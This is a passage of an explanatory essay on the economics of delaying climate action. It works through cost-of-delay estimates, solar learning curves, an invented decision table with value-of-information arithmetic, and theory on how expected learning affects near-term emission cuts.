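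The fourth reason is much weaker for a temperature limit than for a concentration limit. Because warming depends on total emissions, a tonne emitted today uses up about as much of the carbon budget as a tonne emitted in 2040.

There is also less room for delay now. Carbon dioxide is at about 428 parts per million and has recently been rising by about 2.5 a year. At that rate, it would reach 450, a ceiling that allowed some flexibility in 1996, in about nine years. It would take nearly half a century to reach 550, but that is almost double the pre-industrial level.

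Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, argued that the models of the time gave too little weight to inertia. Making the same change to an energy system costs more when it is done quickly. It is therefore cheaper to spread the effort out, and to start early if there is a significant chance that the ceiling on CO2 concentration will turn out to be low. A country that has delayed its cuts and learns in 2010 that the ceiling must be 450 ppm instead of 550 ppm has to change its energy system quickly. Wigley and colleagues had compared paths to a ceiling that was known from the start, which favours delay.

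### Whether clean energy would have become cheap anyway

The third reason on Wigley and colleagues' list looks like a successful prediction. Solar panels cost about a tenth as much in 2020 as in 2010, so a government that waited until 2020 to build a solar farm got far more for its money. The world gained by waiting if the price fell because time passed and laboratories made discoveries, but if it fell because governments paid people to install panels that were still expensive, the world gained because some governments didn't wait.

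Economists often describe the price with a learning curve. For solar panels, each doubling of the total number ever produced has gone with a fall of about a fifth in the price:

price after *n* doublings ≈ starting price × 0.8ⁿ

Ten doublings of production, about a thousandfold growth, would cut the price by nearly 90%. But the curve alone doesn't show that production caused the fall. Production grew steadily over time, so any improvement that came with time would produce the same curve. Lower prices also increase production, because people buy more panels when they are cheap.

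*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) breaks the cost of a solar panel into parts, such as the price of silicon, the efficiency of the cell and the size of the factory, and calculates how much each contributed to the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012. Public and private research and development was the most important source of savings over the whole period, and larger factories became much more important after 2001. The paper concludes that policies to expand the market were key, since companies built the factories and paid for much of the research because they expected to sell panels.

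This supports Austin, who warned that without a clear policy signal companies would keep putting their research money into fossil fuels. It also partly supports Lempert and Hammitt's decade of preparation, because public research mattered a good deal. It doesn't support waiting for cheap technology without paying for either research or demand.

Deploying a technology does not always lower its cost. Nuclear power stations became more expensive as France built more of them. Small, identical products made in factories seem to improve much faster than huge construction projects, so a government can't assume that subsidising a technology will make it cheap.

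Early buyers also paid a lot for everyone else's benefit. In 2000 Germany guaranteed owners of solar panels about 50 euro cents for each kilowatt-hour, several times the ordinary price of power. Countries that started twenty years later got cheap panels without having to pay such high rates. A single country can therefore do better by waiting, provided that another country goes first. The world as a whole can't rely on this, because there is no one else to go first.

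### Estimates of the economic cost of delay

Analysts have estimated the cost of delay in two main ways. They either hold the climate target fixed and calculate how much more it costs to meet after a delay, or relax the target and calculate the extra climate damage.

*The Cost of Delaying Action to Stem Climate Change* (US Council of Economic Advisers, 2014) estimates the cost of delay both when the original target is still met and when it is missed. Across studies that compared reaching the same target with and without a delay, each decade of delay raised the cost of cutting emissions by about 40% on average. If meeting the target would have cost 2% of output, it would cost about 2.8% after ten years. For a missed target, the report uses a damage function from Nordhaus's model and estimates that 3 °C of warming instead of 2 °C would cost an extra 0.9% of world output every year.

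The 40% average leaves out the worst cases, because a model in which the target can't be met after a delay gives no cost to include. It also assumes that the target is worth meeting. If we learned during the delay that a looser target would do, the extra 40% would not arise. The 0.9% is for a whole degree of warming. A decade's delay that added 0.18 °C would cost about a fifth of that, or 0.16% of output a year, if damage rose linearly with temperature.

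Daniel, Litterman and Wagner (2019) reached far higher figures in *Declining CO2 price paths*. They treated carbon dioxide in the atmosphere as a risky asset with a negative return and assumed that people strongly dislike catastrophic outcomes, in line with how investors price financial risk. In their base case, delaying carbon pricing by one year cost about $1 trillion. The cost rose with the square of the delay, so a ten-year delay cost about $100 trillion.

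Nordhaus estimated that a fifty-year delay would cost $4.1 trillion, a figure Friedman used to argue that waiting is cheap. The other estimate is twenty times as large, for a shorter delay. The two models differ in their assumptions about how likely a catastrophe is, how much people would pay to avoid it, and how heavily to discount the future. Readers can learn very little from either figure without knowing these assumptions. More research on the human share of past warming would do almost nothing to close the gap between the estimates.

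All these estimates also assume that the delay ends on schedule. Few include a chance that it will continue, as it did after 1991.

### How people misjudge accumulation

Support for waiting may partly come from a mistake about how the atmosphere works. John Sterman of MIT and Linda Booth Sweeney of Harvard tested this with graduate students, and summarise the results in openDemocracy's *Why 'wait-and-see' won't do*. The students read a short description of past emissions, carbon dioxide levels and temperatures, taken from non-technical IPCC reports. They then predicted how carbon dioxide and temperature would respond to a change in emissions, a task that needed no mathematics.

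Two-thirds thought that global temperature responds immediately to changes in emissions. An even larger share thought that holding emissions near their current rate would stabilise the climate. The second belief is wrong because people were emitting greenhouse gases at nearly twice the rate at which natural processes removed them, so the gases would keep accumulating in the atmosphere.

In a task reported in *Understanding public complacency about climate change* (2007), participants saw a curve of atmospheric carbon dioxide rising gradually and levelling off by 2100, and had to draw the emissions that would produce it. Many matched the shape of the curve, drawing emissions that also rose and levelled off, although a level concentration requires emissions to fall until they equal removals from the atmosphere.

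People who mistakenly assume that temperature follows emissions up and down will find waiting attractive, because a government could then watch for damage and cut emissions when it appears. Sterman and Booth Sweeney point out that this works for systems with short delays at every step, from noticing the harm and agreeing on a policy to reducing emissions and limiting the damage. The Systems Thinker applied their findings to American policy in 2002. The White House science adviser told a Senate panel that the consequences of warming could be quite severe, while the administration planned to slow the growth of emissions first and stop it later "as the science justifies". As long as emissions keep growing, even slowly, carbon dioxide rises faster every year.

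Their description of very long delays between emissions and warming is now outdated. In 1991 the Los Angeles Times gave the lag as 50 to 100 years, but Ricke and Caldeira (2014) calculated in *Maximum warming occurs about one decade after a carbon dioxide emission* that most of the effect of a given tonne comes much sooner. Surface temperature also roughly stops rising once net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero. The participants who expected a quick response were therefore partly right about the speed, but they were wrong to expect temperature to fall when emissions fell. A government that waits for visible harm can still stop further warming fairly soon after it stops emitting, but getting to zero takes decades, and the harm will remain.

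It is also unclear how much the mistake affects people's politics. Sterman and Booth Sweeney suggest that misconceptions may explain low support for emission cuts better than impatience or scientific uncertainty does. Their experiments show that the misconceptions are common, but not that correcting them changes people's minds about policy. Someone can understand how greenhouse gases accumulate and still think that cutting emissions is too expensive. *Perceived uncertainty and the response to global warming* offers a different explanation, in which people use uncertainty to justify whatever they already favoured and attend mainly to the outcome they fear most, whether that is the ruin of the climate or of the economy.

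## A worked example: act now, start small or wait

The costs of delay and of haste can determine the decision only when they are combined with probabilities. The example below combines them, using invented numbers to illustrate the method. The climate responds to emissions either strongly or weakly, and the government will find out which in ten years, whatever it does. Each total is the cost of cutting emissions plus the damage that remains, in today's money.

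| Policy | High response | Low response |
|---|---|---|
| Act fully now | 10 + 20 = 30 | 10 + 2 = 12 |
| Start small, adjust after ten years | 4 + 8 + 22 = 34 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Wait ten years, then decide | 14 + 30 = 44 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Never act | 0 + 60 = 60 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

Acting fully now costs 10 and leaves damage of 20 if the response proves high, or 2 if it proves low. Starting small costs 4. If the response then proves high, the government spends another 8 and suffers damage of 22. If it proves low, the government spends nothing more and the damage is 4. If the government waits and the response proves high, it spends 14 on hurried cuts and suffers damage of 30, because emissions accumulated while it waited. If the response proves low, it does nothing and the damage is 5.

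Compared with acting fully now, waiting therefore costs an extra 14 if the response is high and saves 7 if it is low.

### Expected costs and thresholds

Let *p* be the probability of a high response. The expected cost of acting fully now is

30*p* + 12(1 − *p*) = 12 + 18*p*

and the other rows work the same way:

| Policy | Expected cost | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
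| Act fully now | 12 + 18*p* | 13.8 | 19.2 | 24.6 |
| Start small | 8 + 26*p* | 10.6 | 18.4 | 26.2 |
| Wait ten years | 5 + 39*p* | 8.9 | 20.6 | 32.3 |
| Never act | 5 + 55*p* | 10.5 | 27.0 | 43.5 |

Waiting and starting small cost the same when 5 + 39*p* = 8 + 26*p*, which gives *p* = 3/13, or about 0.23. Starting small and acting fully cost the same when 8 + 26*p* = 12 + 18*p*, which gives *p* = 0.5. So waiting is best when *p* is below 0.23, starting small is best between 0.23 and 0.5, and acting fully is best above 0.5. Waiting is at least as good as never acting at every probability.

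If the small start were not available, the government would switch from waiting to full action at *p* = 1/3. When it is available, starting small is the best choice for *p* between 0.23 and 0.5, so a debate limited to "act or wait" can leave out the best option.

These thresholds assume that the government cares only about the average cost. A government that is especially worried about the worst outcomes would act at lower probabilities. People who can't agree on *p* can use rules that don't depend on it, such as minimising the largest regret.

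### When the answer does not arrive

The table is based on the assumption that the government will know the truth in ten years, which favours waiting. If instead *p* is 0.4 and the ten years bring no answer, the government has to choose without knowing which case it faces. If it takes late action, it pays 44 in the high case and 18 in the low case (14 for the cuts and 4 in damage), an average of 28.4. If it does nothing, the average is 27. Waiting therefore costs at least 27, compared with 20.6 if the answer arrives. Acting fully now still costs 19.2, because that cost doesn't depend on getting an answer.

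Starting small also does worse if the answer doesn't arrive in time. Suppose that leaving the small start unexpanded brings the total to 54 in the high case, and that expanding it needlessly brings the total to 15 in the low case. Without the answer, it is then better to expand, at an average cost of 22.6, but acting fully now becomes the best policy at *p* = 0.4. Starting small beats acting fully now only if the chance of getting the answer on time is above about 81%. That is a demanding condition, because *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* finds that even 80 more years of observations may not pin down a high sensitivity.

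Gasser, Rezai and colleagues (2026), in *Negative emissions to mitigate Earth system risks*, made a similar comparison with a far more detailed model. They calculated one plan for a planner who never learns how the Earth system responds, and a separate plan for each of 600 possible responses, assuming the planner knew the response from the start. When they weighed costs against damage, the plan without learning reached net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2041, about two decades earlier than the median of the other plans. When the goal was instead an even chance of staying below 2 °C, the difference was only three years. They expect real learning to fall between these extremes, and argue that it would have to be very fast to make much difference to the carbon price in 2030.

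### What the answer is worth

The value of information is how much the expected result improves if the government knows a fact before deciding. If the government in the example learned the truth today, it would act fully in the high case, at a cost of 30, and do nothing in the low case, at a cost of 5. With *p* at 0.4, the expected cost is

0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 5 = 15

Without the answer today, the best policy is to start small, at 18.4. Having the answer today instead of in ten years is therefore worth 18.4 − 15 = 3.4. This is the value of perfect information, which *Value of Information* (2017) explains is an upper limit on the expected gain from any new data.

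Real research is less reliable. Suppose a study available today would give the right answer 80% of the time. If it indicated a high response, *p* would rise to 0.73 and the government would act fully. If it indicated a low one, *p* would fall to 0.14 and the government would wait. The expected cost would be about 17, so the study is worth about 1.4. A study that was right 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because it would move *p* to 0.5 or 0.31, and starting small would still be the best choice at either value. A more precise attribution estimate could easily be like this second study, because it would still leave a wide range for future warming.

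The 3.4 is a good reason to fund research. If a research programme costing 1 could deliver the answer now, the government should pay for it. But waiting doesn't bring the answer any sooner than starting small does, and at *p* = 0.4 its expected cost is 2.2 higher (20.6 instead of 18.4).

Delay can even make information look more valuable than it is. For a government committed to waiting, learning the truth today would be worth 20.6 − 15 = 5.6. The extra 2.2 is the loss from choosing the wrong policy, which the early answer would let the government avoid.

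Waiting makes sense when the answer will come soon. If it were one year away, and the extra cost of delay built up evenly over the ten years, waiting would cost about 15.6 at *p* = 0.4, less than any figure in the table. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reaches the same general conclusion in a textbook exercise, where waiting can be best if learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of fast tipping points favour early action.

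### Published estimates of the value of climate information

Economists have done this calculation with models of the whole world economy. Chris Hope of the University of Cambridge estimated the value of halving the uncertainty range for the transient climate response, which he took to be 1 to 2.8 °C. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *The value of climate change research* (2015), he valued this at $10.3 trillion if governments could adjust emissions in response to the new knowledge by 2020, and $9.7 trillion if they could do so by 2030.

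Learning the answer ten years later reduces its value by only 6% in Hope's model, but by about four-fifths in the invented example, from 4.2 to 0.8 relative to never learning. A supporter of waiting could fairly cite Hope's figures as evidence that late knowledge is still useful. They don't show that emissions should continue unchecked until it arrives, and Hope acknowledged that the knowledge has this value only if governments re-optimise emissions once they have it.

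Hope also used his model to test a lower transient response. Carbon Brief's *Reconciling the science, economics and policy of climate sensitivity* reports that reducing it from 1.8 to 1.4 °C lowered the social cost of carbon, the damage from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide, from about $100 to about $80. A government that learned the response was 1.4 °C would drop measures costing between $80 and $100 a tonne and keep the cheaper ones. Information can therefore be worth a great deal worldwide even if it doesn't show that climate policy was unnecessary.

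Cooke, Golub and colleagues (2016), in *Using the social cost of carbon to value earth observing systems*, estimated the value of a proposed set of more accurate satellites. They assumed the world would continue business as usual until its instruments showed, with 95% confidence, that the planet was warming by at least 0.2 °C per decade. It would then switch to whichever of four emission paths had the greatest expected net benefit. If climate sensitivity were between about 3.4 and 4.7 °C, the new satellites would trigger the switch in 2040. Existing satellites would trigger it that early only if sensitivity were above 8.5 °C.

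The gain from the earlier warning was $16.7 trillion with a discount rate of 2.5%, $9 trillion at 3%, and $1.07 trillion at 5%. Doubling the discount rate cut the gain by more than 90%. Cooke and colleagues also assumed that scientists would have greatly reduced the uncertainty about aerosols by 2020, which hasn't happened.

The more important assumption is that the world does nothing until the signal comes. The government that has committed itself to waiting is in the same position, and early information is worth 5.6 to it instead of 3.4. If the world has already started cutting emissions, better satellites should be worth less than these figures. They would probably still be well worth their cost, since Cooke and colleagues report that each year of delay in launching them costs $250 billion, about 30 times the cost of tripling the world's investment in climate observations.

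One of their results shows that information can do harm. If the world was committed to responding with the most drastic path, the better satellites left it $1.2 trillion worse off at a 5% discount rate, because it started an overpriced policy sooner.

Early knowledge of climate sensitivity is also worth less when governments have a fallback option. In *The value of information about solar geoengineering*, Harding, Belaia and Keith (2022) used an extended version of Nordhaus's model with a 3% discount rate. They estimated that perfect knowledge of equilibrium climate sensitivity in 2020 would have been worth about $18 trillion, but only about $6 trillion if governments could also reflect sunlight away from the planet. This is because the fallback makes a high sensitivity less damaging. The knowledge was also worth less the later it arrived.

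Their results show a weakness of the four-row table. They found that a one-third reduction, by 2030, in the uncertainty about how well reflecting sunlight works would be worth about $4.5 trillion, roughly half the value of perfect information. In the table, a weak study is worth nothing because it can't move the government from one row to another. Real governments can adjust a carbon price by a few dollars, so even modest evidence usually has some value.

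The highest estimates come from Mori and Shiogama (2018), in *The value of knowledge accumulation on climate sensitivity uncertainty*. They gave a planner eight equally likely values of climate sensitivity and let observations narrow these to three by 2040 and two by 2050. With a 2 °C limit, this gradual learning was worth $298 trillion over the century, or 2.2% of output, and full knowledge from the start was worth $528 trillion. With a 2.5 °C limit, the figures were $109 trillion and $116 trillion. A strict limit makes information more valuable because a planner who can't learn has to cut emissions as if sensitivity were high.

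These totals are large partly because Mori and Shiogama didn't discount the future. Their model couldn't meet the 2 °C limit for the two highest sensitivities, so they relaxed it to 2.5 °C in those cases. Even so, the planner who expects to learn cuts energy emissions to about 12 billion tonnes by 2030, roughly half their level in 2000. Mori and Shiogama conclude that, for anyone serious about a strict limit, the decision "should not be delayed".

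These estimates should not be added together. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) notes that knowing two facts can be worth more or less than the sum of their separate values.

### Which inputs to challenge first

At *p* = 0.4, starting small is better than waiting by 2.2. The table below shows how much each input would have to change, with the others fixed, for waiting to do equally well.

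| Input | Value used | Value at which waiting ties with starting small |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a high response | 0.4 | 0.23 |
| Damage after late action, high response | 30 | 24.5 |
| Cost of late action | 14 | 8.5 |
| Cost of the small start | 4 | 6.2 |
| Damage if nobody ever acts, high response | 60 | none |

The most alarming number, the 60, does not affect this comparison as long as the answer arrives and the government responds to it, so raising it to 100 would not strengthen the case for early action. The damage added by ten years of delay matters much more. Acting fully now leaves damage of 20, while acting late leaves 30. If that gap were 4.5 instead of 10, waiting would be as good as starting small.

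Clean technology may become cheaper, which would reduce the cost of waiting, but it would also help a government that starts small and expands later. If all action taken after ten years cost 40% less, the threshold between waiting and starting small would rise only from 0.23 to 0.28, while the threshold for acting fully would rise from 0.5 to 0.83. A small start would therefore be the best choice over a much wider range. There is also reason to expect late action to cost more. Bauer, McIsaac and Hallegatte (2025), in *Decarbonization Investment Strategies in an Uncertain Climate*, modelled an economy in which rapid change is expensive, for instance because skilled workers are scarce, and found that uncertainty about the climate raises the cost of policy.

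More climate research may not be the best way to improve the inputs. *Solving decision problems with endogenous uncertainty and conditional information revelation* (2023) models a planner who can pay for research on technology, on the climate, or on both. In that model, climate sensitivity mattered considerably less than how steeply damage rises with temperature. Climate research changed expected costs by about a tenth as much as technology research did, though it markedly changed how far the planner cut emissions.

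The costs in the table also depend on the government acting on bad news. If there is only an even chance that it will, the expected cost of waiting becomes 5 + 47*p* and that of starting small becomes 8 + 36*p*, since starting small also relies on a second step. Starting small is then never the best policy, and the government should switch from waiting to full action at *p* = 0.24. This assumes that full action survives the next election. If voters would repeal an expensive policy but tolerate a cheap one, starting small regains some of its advantage.

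## Whether expected learning calls for more or less action today

In the worked example, expecting an answer in ten years could change the choice from acting fully now to starting small. Friedman treats expected learning as a general reason to do less now. Economists have studied this question since the 1970s and have found that expected learning calls for less action today in some cases, more in others, and no change in many.

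### Two kinds of irreversibility

Suppose a government can flood a valley to make a reservoir worth 10. Left alone, the valley is equally likely to prove worth 4 or 14, an average of 9. If the government has to decide once and for all, it should build. But if it will learn the valley's value in a few years, and waiting costs 1, it can build then if the value is 4 and leave the valley alone if the value is 14. That plan is worth (10 + 14) ÷ 2 − 1 = 11, which is better than building now. Compared with a promise never to build, keeping the choice open is worth an extra 2, which is the option value.

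Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published the original versions of this argument in 1974. As Webster recounts, the argument applied to climate is that emissions, like the reservoir, are hard to undo, so a government that expects to learn more should emit less in the meantime.

The same arithmetic applies to money spent on a plant that captures carbon dioxide and has almost no other use. A government that expects to learn more should delay building the plant, and so emit more in the meantime. Webster lists Robert Pindyck, Alistair Ulph and David Ulph among the economists on this side.

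Charles Kolstad and the Ulphs also doubted that the irreversibility of emissions mattered much in practice. It constrains a government only if, after bad news, the government would want to cut its emissions below zero, and damage in their models was never severe enough for that. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) also thought this situation rather unlikely in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*.

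Expected learning now looks more likely to call for more action today, at least for a government that wants to stay below 1.5 °C, because the remaining carbon budget is nearly gone. A government that weighs costs against damage, with no fixed limit, may never have this reason to do more today. *Learning about climate change and implications for near-term policy* (Webster, Jakobovits and Norton, 2008) compared the two aims using a version of Nordhaus's model and found that the effect of learning on near-term policy depends strongly on which aim the government has.

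### Epstein's condition

In 1980 Larry Epstein found a general test for whether expected learning calls for higher or lower emissions today. The test uses the future cost of emitting one more tonne today, assuming that later governments respond sensibly to whatever they believe by then. Learning replaces today's middling belief with one of several possible beliefs that are more extreme but average out to it. Expected learning is a reason to emit less today if the extra tonne would cost more on average under the extreme beliefs than under the middling one, and a reason to emit more if it would cost less.

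Suppose that without any policy the world would emit 100 units in each of two periods. The marginal cost of cutting emissions equals the number of units already cut, so each unit costs a little more to cut than the last. Climate damage is equally likely to be zero or severe. If it is severe, one more unit of emissions does damage equal to twice the total emitted over both periods.

If the government never learns which case it is in, it should emit 33 units in each period. If it will learn before the second period, it should emit 50 in the first, and then either 100 or nothing. The prospect of learning therefore increases emissions today, because bad news would lead to deep cuts later, which would keep the total down and make each unit emitted today less harmful. Ulph and Ulph got a result in this direction in 1997, using what Gollier and colleagues call a textbook model of global warming.

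Epstein's test gives a general answer only if the cost of the extra tonne is either convex or concave across all possible beliefs. Webster notes that this condition is too strict for climate change, as the Ulphs had shown. The test also doesn't measure the size of the effect of expected learning or identify when there is none.

### When learning changes nothing today

Webster tried to answer those last two questions. In his model, a government chooses emissions now and again in ten years, and at first doesn't know how severe the damage will be. He compared the extremes of "complete learning", where the government knows the truth before its second choice, and "no learning", where it is as uncertain as before. Any difference between the best first choices in the two cases is the largest effect that learning could have.

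Suppose each tonne does either $50 or $150 of damage, with equal chances, however many other tonnes people emit. Today the government should make every cut that costs less than $100 a tonne, whether or not it expects to learn the true damage later. If it does learn, it will change the threshold to $50 or $150 for later cuts. If it doesn't, the threshold will stay at $100.

Webster proves this more generally. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be emissions in the two periods, and suppose that costs in the second period are

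*c* *x*₂² + *d* *x*₂ + *e* *x*₁² + *f* *x*₁ + *g*

where the coefficients depend on how severe the damage is. First-period emissions affect the total, since they stay in the air and do harm. But the best second choice is *x*₂ = −*d* ÷ 2*c*, which doesn't contain *x*₁. The two decisions are separate, so it makes no difference to the first whether the government will be well informed when it makes the second. Learning can matter only if the formula has a term with both *x*₁ and *x*₂ in it, which means that today's action changes the marginal cost of tomorrow's.

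Today's choices can affect both the harm from later emissions and the cost of cutting them. If damage grows faster than warming, emissions today make later emissions more harmful. A country that builds coal plants now will pay more to cut emissions later, while one that pays for solar panels now may pay less.

### How the odds tip the balance

A link is necessary for learning to matter, but it doesn't determine whether learning calls for more or less action today. Webster explains the direction by comparing the regret of having spent too much before good news with the regret of having done too little before bad news.

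Suppose a technology programme today would reduce the future cost of deep emission cuts from 200 to 100. Deep cuts would prevent damage of 600 if climate change is severe, but only 20 if it is mild. The programme is useful only if the deep cuts happen.

| | Severe damage unlikely | Severe damage likely |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of severe damage | 10% | 90% |
| Expected damage that deep cuts would prevent | 78 | 542 |
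| Value of the programme if the government won't learn | 0 | 100 |
| Value of the programme if the government will learn | 10 | 90 |

In the first case, a government that won't learn never makes the deep cuts, because their expected benefit of 78 is less than even the lower cost of 100, so the programme would be wasted. A government that will learn has a 10% chance of needing the programme, so it should pay up to 10 for it. In the second case, a government that won't learn is certain to make the cuts and should pay up to 100, while one that will learn has a 10% chance of finding out that the cuts are unnecessary.

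The prospect of learning therefore strengthens the case for early action when damage is probably mild but could be severe, and weakens it when damage is probably severe but could be mild. In this example, the effect reverses when the chance of severe damage is about one in six. It is largest at intermediate probabilities. At a 40% chance of severe damage, the prospect of learning reduces the programme's value from 100 to 40. People who consider catastrophe unlikely but possible can't assume that learning always supports early action, because this depends on how unlikely catastrophe is and on what the government would do without learning.

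### Webster's experiment with a climate model

Webster then tried the comparison in a simplified version of MIT's model of the economy and climate. The rich countries covered by the Kyoto Protocol chose how fast their emissions could grow in 2010–2019, with options ranging from full compliance with the Kyoto target to no controls. They chose again for 2020–2100. Three things were uncertain, each with an 80% chance of the first value and a 20% chance of the second:

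- climate sensitivity, 2.5 or 4.5 °C;
- how fast the ocean takes up heat and carbon, with the slow value a fifth of the fast one;
- damage from a given amount of warming, with the high value eight times the low one.

Learning changed the second choice a great deal. There was an 80% chance that the countries would find damage to be lower than expected and emit more after 2020 than they would have without learning, and a 14% chance that they would emit less. But the first choice was to have no controls, with or without learning.

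Webster lengthened the first period to forty years, treated slow ocean uptake as certain, and tried discount rates from 0 to 10%, but learning almost never changed the first-period choice. In one test, learning made a difference only after he raised the probabilities of high sensitivity and slow ocean uptake to 85% each and the probability of high damage to between 95% and 97.5%, which no expert survey supported. He reported the same overall result in the 2002 journal version.

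Webster argued that learning could still matter to climate policy, because his model, like most others of the time, had only weak links between periods. In the model, damage was almost proportional to carbon dioxide over the range that near-term policy could affect, early policy did nothing to improve technology, and the ocean circulation could not collapse. When he let early controls strongly affect the later cost of cutting emissions, learning made the best initial controls stricter if expected damage was moderate and looser if it was high.

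Later models include more of these links. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015) finds that the threat of an irreversible tipping point raises the carbon price immediately and substantially, even with moderate assumptions about its likelihood and impact. *Dynamic determinants of optimal global climate policy* (Grubb, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows that inertia, innovation driven by policy, and dependence on earlier choices affect how much to do now and how much delay costs. Neither paper isolates the effect of learning, but both support Webster's view that the older models left out something important.

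### Why the model recommended no early controls

The damage estimates only partly explain why no controls was the best first choice in Webster's model. It was still the best choice when he made high damage certain and left the chances of high sensitivity and slow ocean uptake at 20%. Only rich countries could cut emissions in the model, while emissions from poorer countries grew without restriction. He also counted costs and damage only up to 2100, and discounted them at 3% a year.

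Estimates of damage have risen since then. In the 2013 version of Nordhaus's model, 1 °C of warming costs 0.266% of world output. A 2017 review by Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner put the loss at 1.15%. *Pricing Climate Risk* (Jensen and Traeger, 2021) uses both estimates, and its figures imply that the higher one raises the best carbon price for 2020 from about $21 to about $85 per tonne of carbon dioxide. This is a different model, so we can't infer what policy would now be best in Webster's, but the best price here is well above zero even with the old damage estimate.

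In *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset*, Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner (2023) priced carbon using a model of decisions under risk that is consistent with the IPCC's latest assessment, and found economic support for the Paris Agreement's temperature targets. A government that cites Webster's experiment as a reason to have no controls today is relying on that experiment's weakest part.

### Prudence and risk aversion

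Attitudes to risk can also determine whether expected learning calls for more or less action today. Gollier and colleagues imagine two economies where people consume a product that may be toxic, and the harm depends on the total amount they have consumed. The economies are identical except that people in one will learn more about the toxicity before they consume again. The question is in which economy people should consume less today.

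Expecting to learn more has two opposing effects on how much people consume now. Better information will let them choose their later consumption more wisely, so they expect to be better off, worry less, and are inclined to consume more now. But they will also respond more strongly to what they learn, which makes their future more variable, and cautious people prepare for that by consuming less now.

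The strength of the first effect depends on risk aversion, and the strength of the second on prudence. If *v* is the utility a person gets from wealth, then

absolute risk aversion *A* = −*v*″ ÷ *v*′

absolute prudence *P* = −*v*‴ ÷ *v*″

Gollier and colleagues proved that expecting better information later justifies more prevention today only if people's prudence is greater than twice their risk aversion. Prudence measures how much more people save when their future income becomes more uncertain. Risk aversion measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to them as they get richer, and so how much they dislike a gamble.

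A common family of utility functions has a single parameter, *γ*, for relative risk aversion. At a wealth of 100, *A* = *γ* ÷ 100 and *P* = (*γ* + 1) ÷ 100, so the condition holds only when *γ* is below 1:

| *γ* | *A* | *P* | *P* ÷ *A* | Effect of better information on consumption today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 3 | lowers it |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 | none |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.5 | raises it |

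Gollier and colleagues calculated the size of the effect in an example with two equally likely levels of toxicity. With *γ* at 0.5, the best consumption today was 10 if people expected no new information. It fell to 4 if they expected a study that would move the odds from 50–50 to 70–30 in one direction or the other, and to below 2 if they also couldn't undo past consumption by consuming a negative amount later. With *γ* at 2, the effects of the study and of that limit worked in opposite directions, and more information could either raise or lower consumption.

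The 2007 version of Nordhaus's model uses a *γ* of 2, and the 2013 version uses 1.45. By this test, a standard climate economist should expect learning to justify somewhat higher emissions today, which is a point in favour of waiting, unless irreversibility outweighs the effect. However, Gollier and colleagues report that estimates of *γ* range from 0.1 to 100. In models like Nordhaus's, *γ* also determines how much people mind inequality between poorer and richer generations, so a modeller may choose its value for reasons largely unrelated to risk.

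The condition is enough by itself only for certain utility functions, for small risks, or for risks with two possible outcomes. Outside those cases, there are always examples in which better information has the opposite effect. Gollier and colleagues offered the result as an economic interpretation of the precautionary principle, but it supports the principle only conditionally.

### What learning does to the carbon price

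Gollier and colleagues suggested that earlier climate models had found little effect from learning because many of them set *γ* to 1, where the two effects cancel out. Jensen and Traeger (2013), in *Optimally Climate Sensitive Policy under Uncertainty & Learning*, provide a test of that explanation, using a version of Nordhaus's model with *γ* set to 2. The planner in their model doesn't know the climate sensitivity and updates an estimate of it every year from the observed temperature.

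If the planner knew that climate sensitivity was 3 °C, the best carbon tax for 2014 would be $10.90 per tonne of carbon dioxide. With an average estimate of 3 °C and a wide range around it, the best tax was $13.20, or 21% higher. With a noisier temperature record, which slowed the planner's learning, it was $13.50. When the record was so noisy that the planner learned almost nothing in a century, the best cut in emissions was 17.7%, compared with 17.8% with normal learning.

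Uncertainty raised the tax by more than a fifth, but expecting to resolve it made almost no difference. Since *γ* was 2, the cancelling-out explanation can't account for this, and Webster's weak links seem the better explanation. Jensen and Traeger also found no good reason to emit more in order to learn faster.

Learning can be very useful even when it doesn't affect today's decision, because it will help later governments make better choices, whatever the present one does. *Optimal Climate Policy When Damages are Unknown* (2020) estimates that learning about climate damage is worth $750 billion.

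Other models give different answers. Jensen and Traeger report that Larry Karp and Jiangfeng Zhang found in 2006 that expected learning considerably reduces early cuts, in a model with a much simpler economy and climate. The length of a model's time steps also matters. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020) points out that a planner can update beliefs every year in a model with annual steps, but only once a decade in one with ten-year steps. The paper also warns that results may be biased because this kind of model leaves out learning through research.

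Jensen and Traeger, in *Structure, Shocks, and Speed*, separate two opposing effects of learning on the carbon price. As the planner learns, the range around the estimate narrows, which lowers the amount that uncertainty adds to the price. But the estimate will also move in an unpredictable direction, which raises that amount.

A modeller needs to include both the narrowing of the range and the movement of the estimate. In the 2013 study, the planner's estimate of sensitivity has a variance of 3 before any learning. Suppose that twenty years of data are expected to reduce it to 1. The other 2 is the variance of where the estimate will be by then, perhaps 2 °C or 4 °C. A modeller who narrows the range but keeps the estimate fixed at 3 °C leaves out two-thirds of the variance and makes waiting look safer than it is.

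Today's carbon price is also lower if later governments can respond to what they observe. In *Pricing Climate Risk*, Jensen and Traeger compared a formula that assumes no such response with a full model that includes it. Uncertainty added about $5.20 per tonne of carbon dioxide to the price in the formula and $4.30 in the full model. When damage grows with the cube of warming, it added about $19 and $13. Jensen and Traeger think most of the gap comes from the later response. Even if all of it does, this response lowers the whole carbon price by only about 4% in the first case and 16% in the second.

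### Uncertainty about the trend

The classic advice about irreversible investments is to wait longer when the future is more uncertain. Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous (2023), in *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*, found that whether this holds depends on the kind of uncertainty. In their model, a government can make one permanent cut in emissions, at a cost it can't recover. The damage from each unit of pollution fluctuates at random but has a long-term trend, either upward, because warming makes things worse, or downward, because technology protects people. The government doesn't know which trend it faces, and learns by observing the damage over time.

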